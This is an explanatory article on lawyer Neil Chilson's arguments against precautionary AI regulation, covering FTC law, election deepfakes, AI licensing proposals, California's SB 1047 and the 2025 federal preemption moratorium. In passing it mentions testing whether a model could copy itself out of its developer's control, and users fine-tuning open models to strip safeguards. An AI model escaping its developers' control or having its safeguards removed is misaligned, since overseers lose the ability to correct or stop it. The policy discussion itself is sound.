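# Neil Chilson's case against precautionary AI regulation and for federal preemption

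## From the FTC to AI policy: Chilson's career and principles up to 2023

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit in Utah. He has testified on AI to both houses of Congress. He argues that the law should punish people who use AI to do harm, rather than make people seek approval before they build it, and that Congress should stop states from writing their own AI rules. The first idea is older, and it draws on his years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices consumer fraud and unfair competition, and on a book about complex systems that he published the year before ChatGPT appeared.

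### Career

Chilson began as a software developer, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' short biography, *Neil Chilson*. He was a graduate student in computer science when students were copying music across their dormitories, and a record company sent him a cease-and-desist letter. That made him curious about copyright law. In Issues in Science and Technology's podcast interview, *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*, he says he did not stay with it because copyright fights happen in Congress and take ten years, and "you're probably going to lose to Disney." He went into telecommunications law instead, where agencies write the rules and a fight can be over in six months.

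He joined the FTC in January 2014 and became an adviser to Maureen Ohlhausen, later its Acting Chairman. He then served as the agency's chief technologist, according to the Abundance Institute's *About Neil*, or its acting chief technologist, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Biography* and the International Center's. In that post he worked on the economics of privacy and convened a workshop on "informational injury", the question of what counts as harm when a company misuses or loses personal data, which anyone who wants the law to wait for harm has to answer.

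After the FTC he worked at Stand Together, a large philanthropic group in the Koch network, then at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, and then at the Abundance Institute. Chris Koopman, who had helped launch the Center, founded the Institute. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes a team of 12 that works on AI and energy and tries to remove regulatory obstacles to new technologies. Koopman says the team speaks for businesses "that don't exist yet".

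The American Prospect reports that almost all of the Institute's staff came from the Center, which the Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman Foundation set up with a joint donation. The staff's background does not show who funds the Institute now. Civic Intelligence, a site that lists nonprofit filings, gives the Institute's 2024 revenue as about $7.1 million but does not list its donors.

### Emergent order and the limits of control

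Chilson's book, *Getting Out of Control* (2021), is ostensibly about leadership. Its central idea is emergent order, which arises from many people's separate decisions with no one directing the whole. Complexity Explorer's catalogue entry for the book lists ant colonies, brains, cities and economies as examples. People inside such systems have less control than they think. Chilson told the Institute for Humane Studies, which held a workshop on the manuscript, that leaders should maximize their influence but be realistic about what they can control.

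Chilson told his newsletter's readers, in *'Getting Out of Control' available September 23*, that several of the book's policy ideas came from his academic article "Seeing (Platforms) Like a State". His reasoning about regulation is roughly that whoever writes a rule for a new technology has to predict how people will use it, which uses will hurt someone, and how companies will respond to the rule. No one person has all that knowledge, and much of it does not exist until people have tried the technology. A rule based on wrong predictions does damage, and officials who believe they are in control can make it worse. The people and companies it affects will also bend it to their own ends. "Law is not like code", Chilson told Issues in Science and Technology, because you don't just write it and watch it run. So the burden should fall on the person who wants the rule, and the rule should wait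 until people have experience with the technology.

This is only a presumption. In the same interview, Chilson accepts the textbook case for intervention, in which a factory pollutes a river because the damage falls on other people. In his view, policy should then put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which is usually, but not always, the factory.

However, if small changes to a complex system can have large and unforeseeable effects, then so can both passing a law and releasing a powerful new product, and ignorance alone does not favor either one. A presumption against rules also requires that private mistakes tend to be small, separate and correctable, while a legal mistake binds everyone at once and is hard to repeal. This is often true, but most of Chilson's disputes have been about whether it is true of AI.

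### Two defaults

The precautionary principle is the rule that a new technology should be restricted until someone shows it to be safe. Permissionless innovation is the opposite default, under which people may build and release a technology unless someone shows harm. Few people hold either view in pure form, and the practical question is who has to prove what, and when.

The case for permissionless innovation depends heavily on costs that nobody sees. A dangerous product that reaches the market leaves victims and makes headlines, but when a rule keeps a useful product off the market, the people it would have helped never find out. Rules also favor companies that can afford lawyers. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee, takes this point from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation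 to keep rivals out. Compliance costs add to established firms' advantage because they burden the smallest firms most.

The case for precaution is strongest when harm cannot be reversed. Waiting for evidence is sensible if the first accident is survivable and teaches something, but it is a poor policy if that accident is the catastrophe, if the damage spreads before anyone can trace it, or if the person responsible could never pay for it. The threat of a lawsuit does not deter someone who expects to be bankrupt or beyond reach. Senator Mark Warner made a version of this argument to a panel that included Chilson in September 2023. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-130*, he objected to the idea that an existing law makes a new one unnecessary. He said that society punishes terrorist murder more heavily than other murder, and that it puts chemical and atomic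 weapons "beyond the pale" although war already has rules. The weapons example shows that society sometimes bans a tool when the harm it could do is very large.

Warner's examples show that the law does not always judge only outcomes, and that the size and permanence of a possible harm can justify an exception. They do not establish that AI belongs in the same category as chemical weapons. Chilson's framework allows such exceptions in principle, but he tends to doubt that a given AI risk qualifies.

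The European Union's AI Act, the best-known precautionary AI law, sorts uses of AI by risk and puts duties on suppliers of high-risk systems before they sell them. In the Issues in Science and Technology interview, Chilson criticizes American states that copy it, naming Colorado as the main example. He calls the approach a "comprehensive, very big, amorphous structure" and says its drafters do not really understand its effects. He also objects that "AI" has no settled meaning, which leaves it unclear what a general AI law covers.

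He instead praises Utah's "learning laboratory," in which a company that is unsure how existing regulation applies to its product can negotiate terms with the state's Department of Commerce. The first company to do so made an app to support teenagers' mental health. It got guidance and some protection from surprise penalties, and the department used what it had learned to propose a bill on mental health apps, a form of which the legislature adopted. Regulators were involved early, but the arrangement was voluntary and covered one product, and the state made a general rule after the department had gained experience with that product.

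### The FTC's tests

Chilson's model for regulating AI is the law he worked with at the FTC. That law is harm-based, so it applies when someone is injured or deceived. It is also technology-neutral, so it applies in the same way whatever tool was used. In *Federal Testimony*, Chilson (2023) pointed out that the FTC had used one standard of deception from its first internet privacy case in 1998 to an August 2023 case against sellers of "AI-boosted" online stores.

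The FTC has two main tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and advertises that pharmacists check its answers, though none do. A subscriber asks whether she can take two drugs together, the chatbot wrongly tells her she can, and she ends up in the hospital. Deception is easy to show because the company made a false claim that a reasonable person would believe and that affects whether to trust the answer. The FTC doesn't need to examine the model, and the violation was complete before anyone fell ill.

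If the company made no claim about pharmacists but knew from complaints that the chatbot often gets drug combinations wrong, and kept selling it, the FTC would turn to unfairness. The subscriber's hospital stay is a substantial injury. She could not easily have avoided it, since she asked because she did not know the answer, though a clear warning beside each answer would help the company's defense. The hardest step is weighing the injury against the chatbot's benefits, because it may also give correct answers to thousands of people who would never have asked a pharmacist. If the company could have blocked such questions at little cost, the harm probably outweighs the benefit.

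The phrase "likely to cause" allows the FTC to act on a foreseeable injury, so harm-based law can apply before harm occurs. But both tests concern what a business does to consumers, so they fit badly when someone uses a model to harm strangers. They also give the agency no general power to inspect a product before its release.

The method also leaves companies less certain of the rules, because they learn what "unfair" means partly by reading about other companies' cases. *The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case* (2024), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, still defends it. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The paper argues that Congress should respond with more case-by-case enforcement, modeled on the FTC's consumer protection work. That would let Congress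 state its intent more clearly and still leave agencies room to adapt. The paper proposes structural safeguards, closer congressional oversight and robust judicial review to address the charge that such enforcement is arbitrary.

Those safeguards matter because the agency's conduct depends heavily on who runs it, and Chilson was critical of the FTC under Lina Khan, its chair during the Biden administration. The Center for Growth and Opportunity lists "The Feds' ChatGPT Probe Threatens Free Speech" among his 2023 articles. He supported enforcing existing law, but evidently not every investigation under it. In his 2025 House testimony, he criticized Khan's competition policy. He said that from March 2023 Khan warned that large technology companies could use their data and computing power to squash rivals, and that the FTC's first post on AI competition after ChatGPT's release ignored how much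 the new tools were disrupting those same companies.

Chilson replied that the field was crowded. One 2024 industry map listed 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the year before, and no cloud provider had much more than 30% of its market. These numbers are evidence against a claim that AI as a whole lacked competitors. They are weaker evidence against Khan's narrower worry about bottlenecks, since a thousand application companies can all depend on one supplier of chips, and Chilson himself wrote of Nvidia's "dominance" in that market. He and Khan were closer on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, than the rest of the testimony suggests. He cited her among the officials who saw these models' benefits for competition.

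### Deepfakes and political speech

Chilson applied these principles to AI most fully on September 27, 2023, at a Senate Committee on Rules and Administration hearing on AI in elections. The senators were considering two bills. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have required a disclaimer on any ad with images or video made wholly or partly by generative AI. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, aimed to ban materially deceptive AI-generated content about candidates.

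Chilson's main argument was that nobody can clearly separate ads that use AI from ads that don't. He described the tools that might go into an imaginary campaign ad: ChatGPT to write the script, a camera that detects faces automatically, and software that removes background noise and power lines or makes the actors appear to speak Hindi. Almost every ad would need the disclaimer, he argued, so it wouldn't help viewers identify the deceptive ones. Lawyers would advise caution, and small campaigns would lose the cheap tools that let them compete with incumbents. Senator Bill Hagerty asked whether using software to make President Biden look younger in a photograph might break such a law. According to Miller's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Chilson replied that it potentially could, and asked why makeup and lighting wouldn't then count too.

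This argument is persuasive against the disclaimer bill but less so against the Klobuchar–Hawley bill, which covered altered content that gives a reasonable person a "fundamentally different" impression from the original. Chilson was right that a truthful edit might do that. But when he restated the provision for emphasis in his written testimony, he dropped the word "fundamentally", which excludes minor edits such as retouching wrinkles. Klobuchar answered that the bill was aimed at fakes such as a video of Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that Republicans should not vote. Steve Simon, Minnesota's Secretary of State, thought courts could manage a materiality test, as they do elsewhere.

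The witnesses also disagreed about how much deepfakes matter. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader, cited a RAND study in which at least a third of more than 2,500 people believed a deepfake was real. Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer, cited research that found deepfakes no more persuasive than media doctored in older ways. Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that the problem is deception, whatever tool is used. Chilson made the same point to the U.S. Senate panel, arguing that the test should be whether the content causes concern, regardless of the tool.

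But it is unclear which neutral law would be adequate. Chilson conceded that the FTC's deception standard would be unconstitutional if applied to political ads. Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, explained in Miller's transcript that election law's ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate applied only to candidates and their campaigns. That leaves defamation law, which is slow. Chilson's own example, Fox News's $787 million settlement with the voting machine company Dominion, came in April 2023 and concerned claims about the 2020 election. Senator Chuck Schumer had warned the same hearing that the damage from a fake could be irreversible, and Potter wanted candidates to be able to get rapid relief in federal court.

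So in politics the demand for neutrality leads to almost no new restrictions, because a rule against all deceptive campaign speech would cover more than the AI bills and conflict with the First Amendment sooner. Chilson seems content with that. He expected AI to produce more political speech without changing the ratio of truth to lies, and he thought distribution, not production, limited people who spread falsehoods. He made modest requests of Congress, asking it to watch how campaigns use the tools and to set up a permanent source of technical advice for federal agencies, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

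## Approval before release: AI licensing and SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

Licensing became a serious proposal in Washington on May 16, 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, and that a model should have to pass specific safety tests before deployment. One test would check whether the model could copy itself out of its developer's control. Gary Marcus, a professor who testified beside Altman, also wanted a new regulator. Later that year, a white paper called "Frontier AI Regulation" developed the idea further. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) summarizes its proposal: the government would set standards for developing and deploying models, then create ways to make companies comply.

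Chilson responded within a day of the hearing with a satire on his Substack newsletter, modeled on Jonathan Swift's "A Modest Proposal" and written with help from ChatGPT. It called for a federal agency to regulate all intelligence, on the grounds that human intelligence had created AI and had brought the world to the brink of disaster many times. His serious point, which he explained on the Federalist Radio Hour podcast, was that "AI" covers diagnostic software, driverless cars, image generators and predictive text on phones, so an AI agency's job would be almost as ill-defined as that of an agency for thinking. He wanted each use of AI regulated by the agency that knows the field, with the vehicle regulator handling driverless cars. For generative AI, which has no obvious existing regulator, he suggested the FTC, though he complained that it had become politicized.

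The satire works well against an agency in charge of everything called AI but less well against a license for models above some capability level, since Congress could set that level without defining AI. Chilson himself said the scope of Altman's request was unclear.

Chilson also objected to licensing on economic grounds. He called it "a pit of cronyism waiting to happen", because the surest way to keep out a competitor is to make it illegal to compete without a certificate. He said that anyone with a computer and a good graphics card could build a model at the time, and that a license would leave the field to companies that could afford to comply. He said Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had used this tactic before. He did not accuse Altman of using it, and noted that cooperation with government had always been part of OpenAI's charter.

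The harm to competition depends on the threshold for requiring a license. A hobbyist with one graphics card cannot train a frontier model, so a license limited to frontier models would mostly burden the few well-funded challengers. That would still reduce competition, but by less than Chilson described.

Chilson did not reject prior approval everywhere. In the same interview, he said there was a better case for rules like those for drugs, medical devices and cars where an AI failure could kill someone, though he suspected that existing regulators in those fields were too cautious. He also set existential risks aside, while saying he was not dismissing them. But the strongest supporters of licensing had those risks in mind, and no regulator of vehicles or medical devices is responsible for them. He complained that the Biden administration's early AI documents demanded accountability without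 saying to whom, and he suspected it was to the administration itself.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a full draft of a licensing law for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*. The act would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

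The agency's rules would have grown stricter with a model's likely danger. A model whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) would at first have counted as low-concern and faced no restrictions. Above that line, a developer would have had to register its training plan, test the model monthly, and stop training if the model scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks. A model that reached such a score, or was at or near the frontier, would have become high-concern, and its developer would have needed permits. The agency would also have defined an "extremely high-concern" class within a year. The criteria it had to consider included mathematical proof that the system was safely aligned, which Mowshowitz thought nobody could supply.

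The four permits would have covered hardware, training, possession and deployment. The hardware permit would have applied to a particular collection of chips, and the training permit to a particular system. The third would have let a company possess one set of weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, and the fourth would have let it offer the final version to a stated group of users. A substantial change at any stage would have required a new application. Three judges, picked at random from the agency's panel, would have scored each application within 60 days, and a rejected company could have appealed within the agency and then in court. Makers of specialized tools, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, could have used a form of less than two pages.

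Some of this supports Chilson's fear of cronyism. The judges would have scored applicants partly on their resources, their reputation, and their demonstrated ability to forecast what their models could do. A new company has little to show on any of these. Mowshowitz, who favored the bill's general approach, wrote that this could lock out newcomers or let the government deny a permit to someone it disliked.

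The bill would also have let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with the consent of Congress. During an emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, limited access to hardware or stopped frontier AI work altogether.

Chilson called it "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career, and a jobs program for "doomers who want to regulate math". He also said a six-paragraph passage was an attempt to get around any check from Congress or the courts.

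Part of that passage concerned the Congressional Review Act, under which Congress can reject an agency's new rule by a joint resolution. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same". Under the model bill, a rule would count as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20% or more. If Congress had rejected a rule for models above 10^26 FLOP, the agency could have reissued it at 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The new rule would have been stricter, because it would also have covered some smaller models. If Congress had rejected that as well, the agency could have moved to 0.64 × 10^26. It could also have kept the threshold and raised a $1 million fine to $1.2 million. Each rejection would have needed votes in both houses and the signature of the president who had appointed the agency's head, or enough votes to override a veto.

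Other paragraphs would have let the agency skip the usual waiting period for an urgent rule and required courts to read its powers broadly. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring criterion, a court could have set the change aside only on clear and convincing evidence either that setting it aside posed no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The first test is close to the precautionary principle written as a rule of evidence, because the challenger would have had to prove safety.

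Mowshowitz conceded that Chilson had "a strong point" about the 20% clause and wanted the clause removed entirely. He also disliked the standard for courts, though he thought its two exceptions left reasonable room for review. He dismissed the talk of math and jobs programs. The phrase "regulate math" is a weak argument, because it applies equally to any rule about software and doesn't help distinguish dangerous programs from harmless ones. Chilson's claim that the passage bypassed *any* check was also too strong, since Congress could still have rejected each rule and courts could have struck down rules that exceeded the agency's authority.

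Mowshowitz defended the core of the bill, which was to monitor the hardware and training of frontier models, require precautions and a permit once a model became dangerous enough, and forbid the next step when nobody knew how to take it safely. He thought the 10^24 threshold was too low and was less sure about the agency's wide discretion and emergency powers, but he knew of no better alternative. He asked whether a president who learned that an AI system posed an imminent threat should wait for Congress to pass a law. He also said that anyone who sees little catastrophic risk in future models should oppose every version of the bill. That seems right, so better drafting would not have won Chilson over, although it would have removed his best example.

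### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have had developers assess their own models instead of applying for licenses. The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that assessed its model badly. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses at the end of August.

SB 1047 covered only two kinds of model. The first was a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The second was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the thresholds for operations from 2027. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the covered models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

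SB 1047 defined "critical harms" as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

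Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. After that, it had to undergo yearly audits by an outside firm, submit yearly statements of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

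The main fine applied to violations that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages or a court order requiring a developer to comply.

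### Chilson's objections and the final text

Chilson was the first signatory of the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), addressed to Wiener and the legislature that June. The letter discussed an earlier version of the bill, and later amendments addressed some of the signatories' points.

Their first complaint was that the bill codified the precautionary principle. They said developers would have to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models, and would face criminal as well as civil liability for what others did. The final bill required no such guarantee, only reasonable care against unreasonable risk, which is roughly the standard that negligence law applies to everyone. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a hostile account published by From the New World, conceded that the amendments had improved the bill,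 especially on criminal liability. But the duties still began before training, when no one had been hurt, so Chilson's general objection to rules of this kind still applied, even though the letter's description of the rule was no longer accurate.

The signatories also warned that compliance would be expensive for many companies and would discourage startups. They cited safety guidance from several sources and fees for a new Frontier Model Division. The final version replaced the Division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve the state agency's regulations, and required developers only to "consider" outside guidance. Audits and protocols cost money, but hardly any startup spends $100 million on computing for a single model. The more plausible harm to startups was indirect, since larger companies might stop sharing their models with them.

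The letter's objection to the $100 million threshold held up better. The signatories pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so one company could fall under the law while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later escaped it. If a training run costs $120 million and prices then fall by a quarter, the second company pays $90 million for the same run and has no duties. The final text measured the cost by the average price of cloud computing when training starts, but it left this flaw in place because it kept the dollar figure and adjusted it only for inflation. The obvious repair is to base the duties on what a model can do, but that would bring in more companies, including smaller ones, and so add to the compliance costs the signatories complained about.

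Chilson made a different argument in September, when he signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. In a comment printed with it, he wrote that companies would have to guess what courts would later find reasonable. He argued that their safest course would be to do what everyone else did, so the law would "freeze AI safety practices at their current state" and leave an "AI Safety monoculture".

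The text gives this some support. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. A cautious lawyer could well read that as advice to copy competitors' protocols. But a superior protocol counted in the developer's favor, the court was to consider separately how well the developer had investigated risks, and no factor was conclusive. The greatest legal risk would fall on a developer whose method was new and better but hard to prove better after a disaster.

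This argument also poses a difficulty for Chilson, because the FTC's case-by-case method, which he had praised on the podcast, leaves companies guessing too. If uncertainty about a standard produces a monoculture, his preferred system could produce one too, though perhaps with smaller sums at stake in each case.

### Open-weight models

The dispute over open-weight models was harder to settle by amendment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user, fix a fault or switch the model off, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and it can do none of these things to the copies. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Any law that requires a developer to keep control of a model therefore burdens open release the most. Mowshowitz saw the same effect in the Center for AI Policy's bill. The bill called on the agency to weigh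 the benefits of open models, but he thought a high-concern model with open weights would fail most of the criteria for deployment, such as plans to trace its use and to shut it down.

The June letter's signatories accepted that SB 1047 would not ban any existing open model, but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. They warned that it would also hurt safety researchers, because they need to study open models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, argued that the bill would stifle innovation. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, maintained in *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even the amended bill had "effectively foreclosed open-sourcing large models".

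According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer" and that the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning reflected the open-source community's concerns. The bill's text supports both points. "Full shutdown" meant stopping the developer's own training and the copies it controlled, so no one had to recall weights that others had downloaded. Anyone whose spending on fine-tuning an open model met the threshold became the developer of the result and took on a developer's duties. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* had already reported Mowshowitz's finding that people who said an earlier version of the bill would ban open-source AI were misrepresenting it.

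But the shutdown clause was not the only burden on open release. The developer also had to take reasonable care that copies and modified versions of its model did not cause critical harm, and its protocol had to describe how it tested for the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards. (The definition of a modified version is oddly worded. Read literally, it covers fine-tuned copies only when the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that worries people most. This looks like a drafting slip.)

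Two companies might have equally capable models, either of which could help a novice make a biological weapon if its safeguards were off. The company that ran its model on its own servers could add filters, monitor its users and argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. The company that wanted to publish its weights would have to assume that someone would remove the filters, and it probably could not release the model lawfully. If neither model could help make such a weapon, both companies could release theirs. So Chilson and the other signatories were right that the bill treated open release less favorably. But it would have phased out open models at the frontier only if those models turned out to be very dangerous, in which case many people would want the law to stop them.

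Chilson's own remarks about phishing show the problem on a smaller scale. He told the podcast that he worried about AI-written scam emails. Part of the answer, he said, was the safety layer companies put above their models, which can spot suspicious patterns when someone generates such emails in bulk. A scammer who runs an open-weight model at home can leave that layer out. Chilson's other remedies, such as two-factor authentication and warier readers, still work.

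### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This is not the pattern Chilson's theory of licensing would suggest. OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for licenses in 2023, yet the company opposed SB 1047, which required none. A rule can still entrench big companies that opposed it, so this doesn't refute Chilson's prediction about effects. But it does make it hard to see the bill as the incumbents' own scheme, as several signatories of the veto letter did. The bill's supporters also included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*.

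Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, as Chilson had asked, but rejected much of Chilson's case against it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. That is close to Chilson's view that the law should focus on uses. But Newsom also feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security because it left out smaller, specialized models that might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wanted "proactive guardrails", and thought that the state might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

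Newsom's veto message seemed inconsistent to Mowshowitz, who discussed it in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Newsom wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, but the bill mainly required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow one. Wiener had argued for acting early, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him: "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." The following year Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as a streamlined successor, with civil penalties of at most $1 million.

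## The attempt to suspend state AI laws in 2025

Newsom's veto stopped one bill, but legislators in other states kept writing others. In March and April 2025, Chilson asked the Trump administration and Congress to block such state laws through federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May, House Republicans put a version of this into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. Their moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

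### What the House passed

The House approved the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The bill, the US House of Representatives' *HR 1*, would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, and federal law would still have applied.

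The definitions were broad. An "automated decision system" was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. An ordinary credit-scoring formula would qualify. A ban on regulating AI also requires a definition of AI, and Chilson had long objected that nobody can define AI well enough to regulate it.

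The House exempted laws from the moratorium if their primary purpose and effect was to ease the deployment of AI. Even those laws could not put requirements on AI unless federal law imposed them, or a generally applicable law imposed them equally on comparable systems. Shortly before the vote, the House added a separate exception for provisions that carry a criminal penalty. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 existing laws, ranging from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

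### Defeat in the Senate

The House had put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes from such bills provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to satisfy the rule by attaching the moratorium to BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband. His June 5 text required states to go ten years without enforcing AI laws to receive BEAD money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*.

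Alvarez (2025) writes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a critical report for the Center for American Progress, that Cruz revised the text after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns. But it remained unclear whether a state that defied the moratorium would risk only a share of $500 million in new funds or its share of the whole $42.5 billion program. The Senate version also dropped the exception for criminal laws. Alvarez warned that this could have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

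Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version. It exempted some kinds of law unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That condition removed much of the exemptions' effect, since a law written to fix a problem that AI causes will usually burden AI more than anything else. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying that Congress should first pass its own protections for children's safety and privacy online.

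Cruz withdrew the compromise, and early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* still described as lasting ten years. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, blames its defeat on bad drafting and the reconciliation rules, and doesn't claim that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

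### Chilson's spillover argument

Chilson's case for preemption starts from the number of state bills. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) counted more than 700 by the end of February and expected over 1,000 by the end of the legislative sessions. In his House testimony on April 2, Chilson put the figure above 900. He argued that conflicting state requirements would add to the compliance costs that favor large companies.

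He then argues that one state's rule can bind products sold everywhere. A company that sells one product nationally may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large state's rules than to build separate versions. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Chilson gives the example of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rulemaking on automated decision-making, which he says forces nationwide companies to reengineer their products.

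Chilson answers people who call the states laboratories of democracy with an analogy to a chemist's fume hood, which keeps dangerous vapors out of the room. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Reason. In his analogy, the escaped fumes are pollution that can choke innovation across the country.

The comparison fits his older principles, since he accepts intervention when a factory's pollution harms people downstream. A company in Ohio can't vote out California's regulators. But some rules affect other states more than others. A developer trains a model once, so a state that regulates training regulates it for everyone, but a company can limit a disclosure notice to users in one state. Some rules have little effect outside the state, such as New Hampshire's limits on police use of real-time facial recognition, or a Texas court's requirement that lawyers certify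 they haven't used AI to invent citations. The moratorium arguably covered all of these. Chilson had told the House subcommittee that some state bills were "helpful and targeted on state-related concerns", but the House text contained no such distinction.

Lax state rules can have spillovers too, because a model built in a permissive state can injure people in a strict one. In *AI Federalism*, an essay critical of the moratorium, Bullock (2025) accepts that the federal government would ideally lead on frontier AI development because that development is largely interstate commerce. So the spillover argument supports a national rule on how companies build models much better than it supports a ban on nearly every state AI law.

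The bill counts are weaker evidence than they seem. NCSL (2025), the national association of state legislatures, counted about 550 AI bills that session, roughly half the figure Chilson's side used. Trackers may differ on what counts as an AI bill. Bullock adds that most bills never pass and that the vast majority of those that do won't meaningfully burden developers. Alvarez concedes that few of the state protections had taken effect. This also weakens the critics' case, because laws that barely bind anyone don't yet protect many people. Most of what was at stake depended on laws that states had not yet written.

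### Would existing law have survived?

On May 19, more than 100 organizations told Congress in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that the moratorium was a "total immunity provision" under which a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being held accountable. They also argued that holding companies accountable speeds adoption, because people adopt a new technology once they can trust it, as they did with the automobile.

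Chilson replied the next day in a social media thread. He argued that tort, civil rights and consumer protection law would all remain in force, and that adoption of a technology comes before its regulation.

"Total immunity" was an exaggeration, because federal law would have stayed in force. The signatories themselves assumed that "laws of general applicability, such as tort" would too, since they worried that regulators would lack the information to enforce them.

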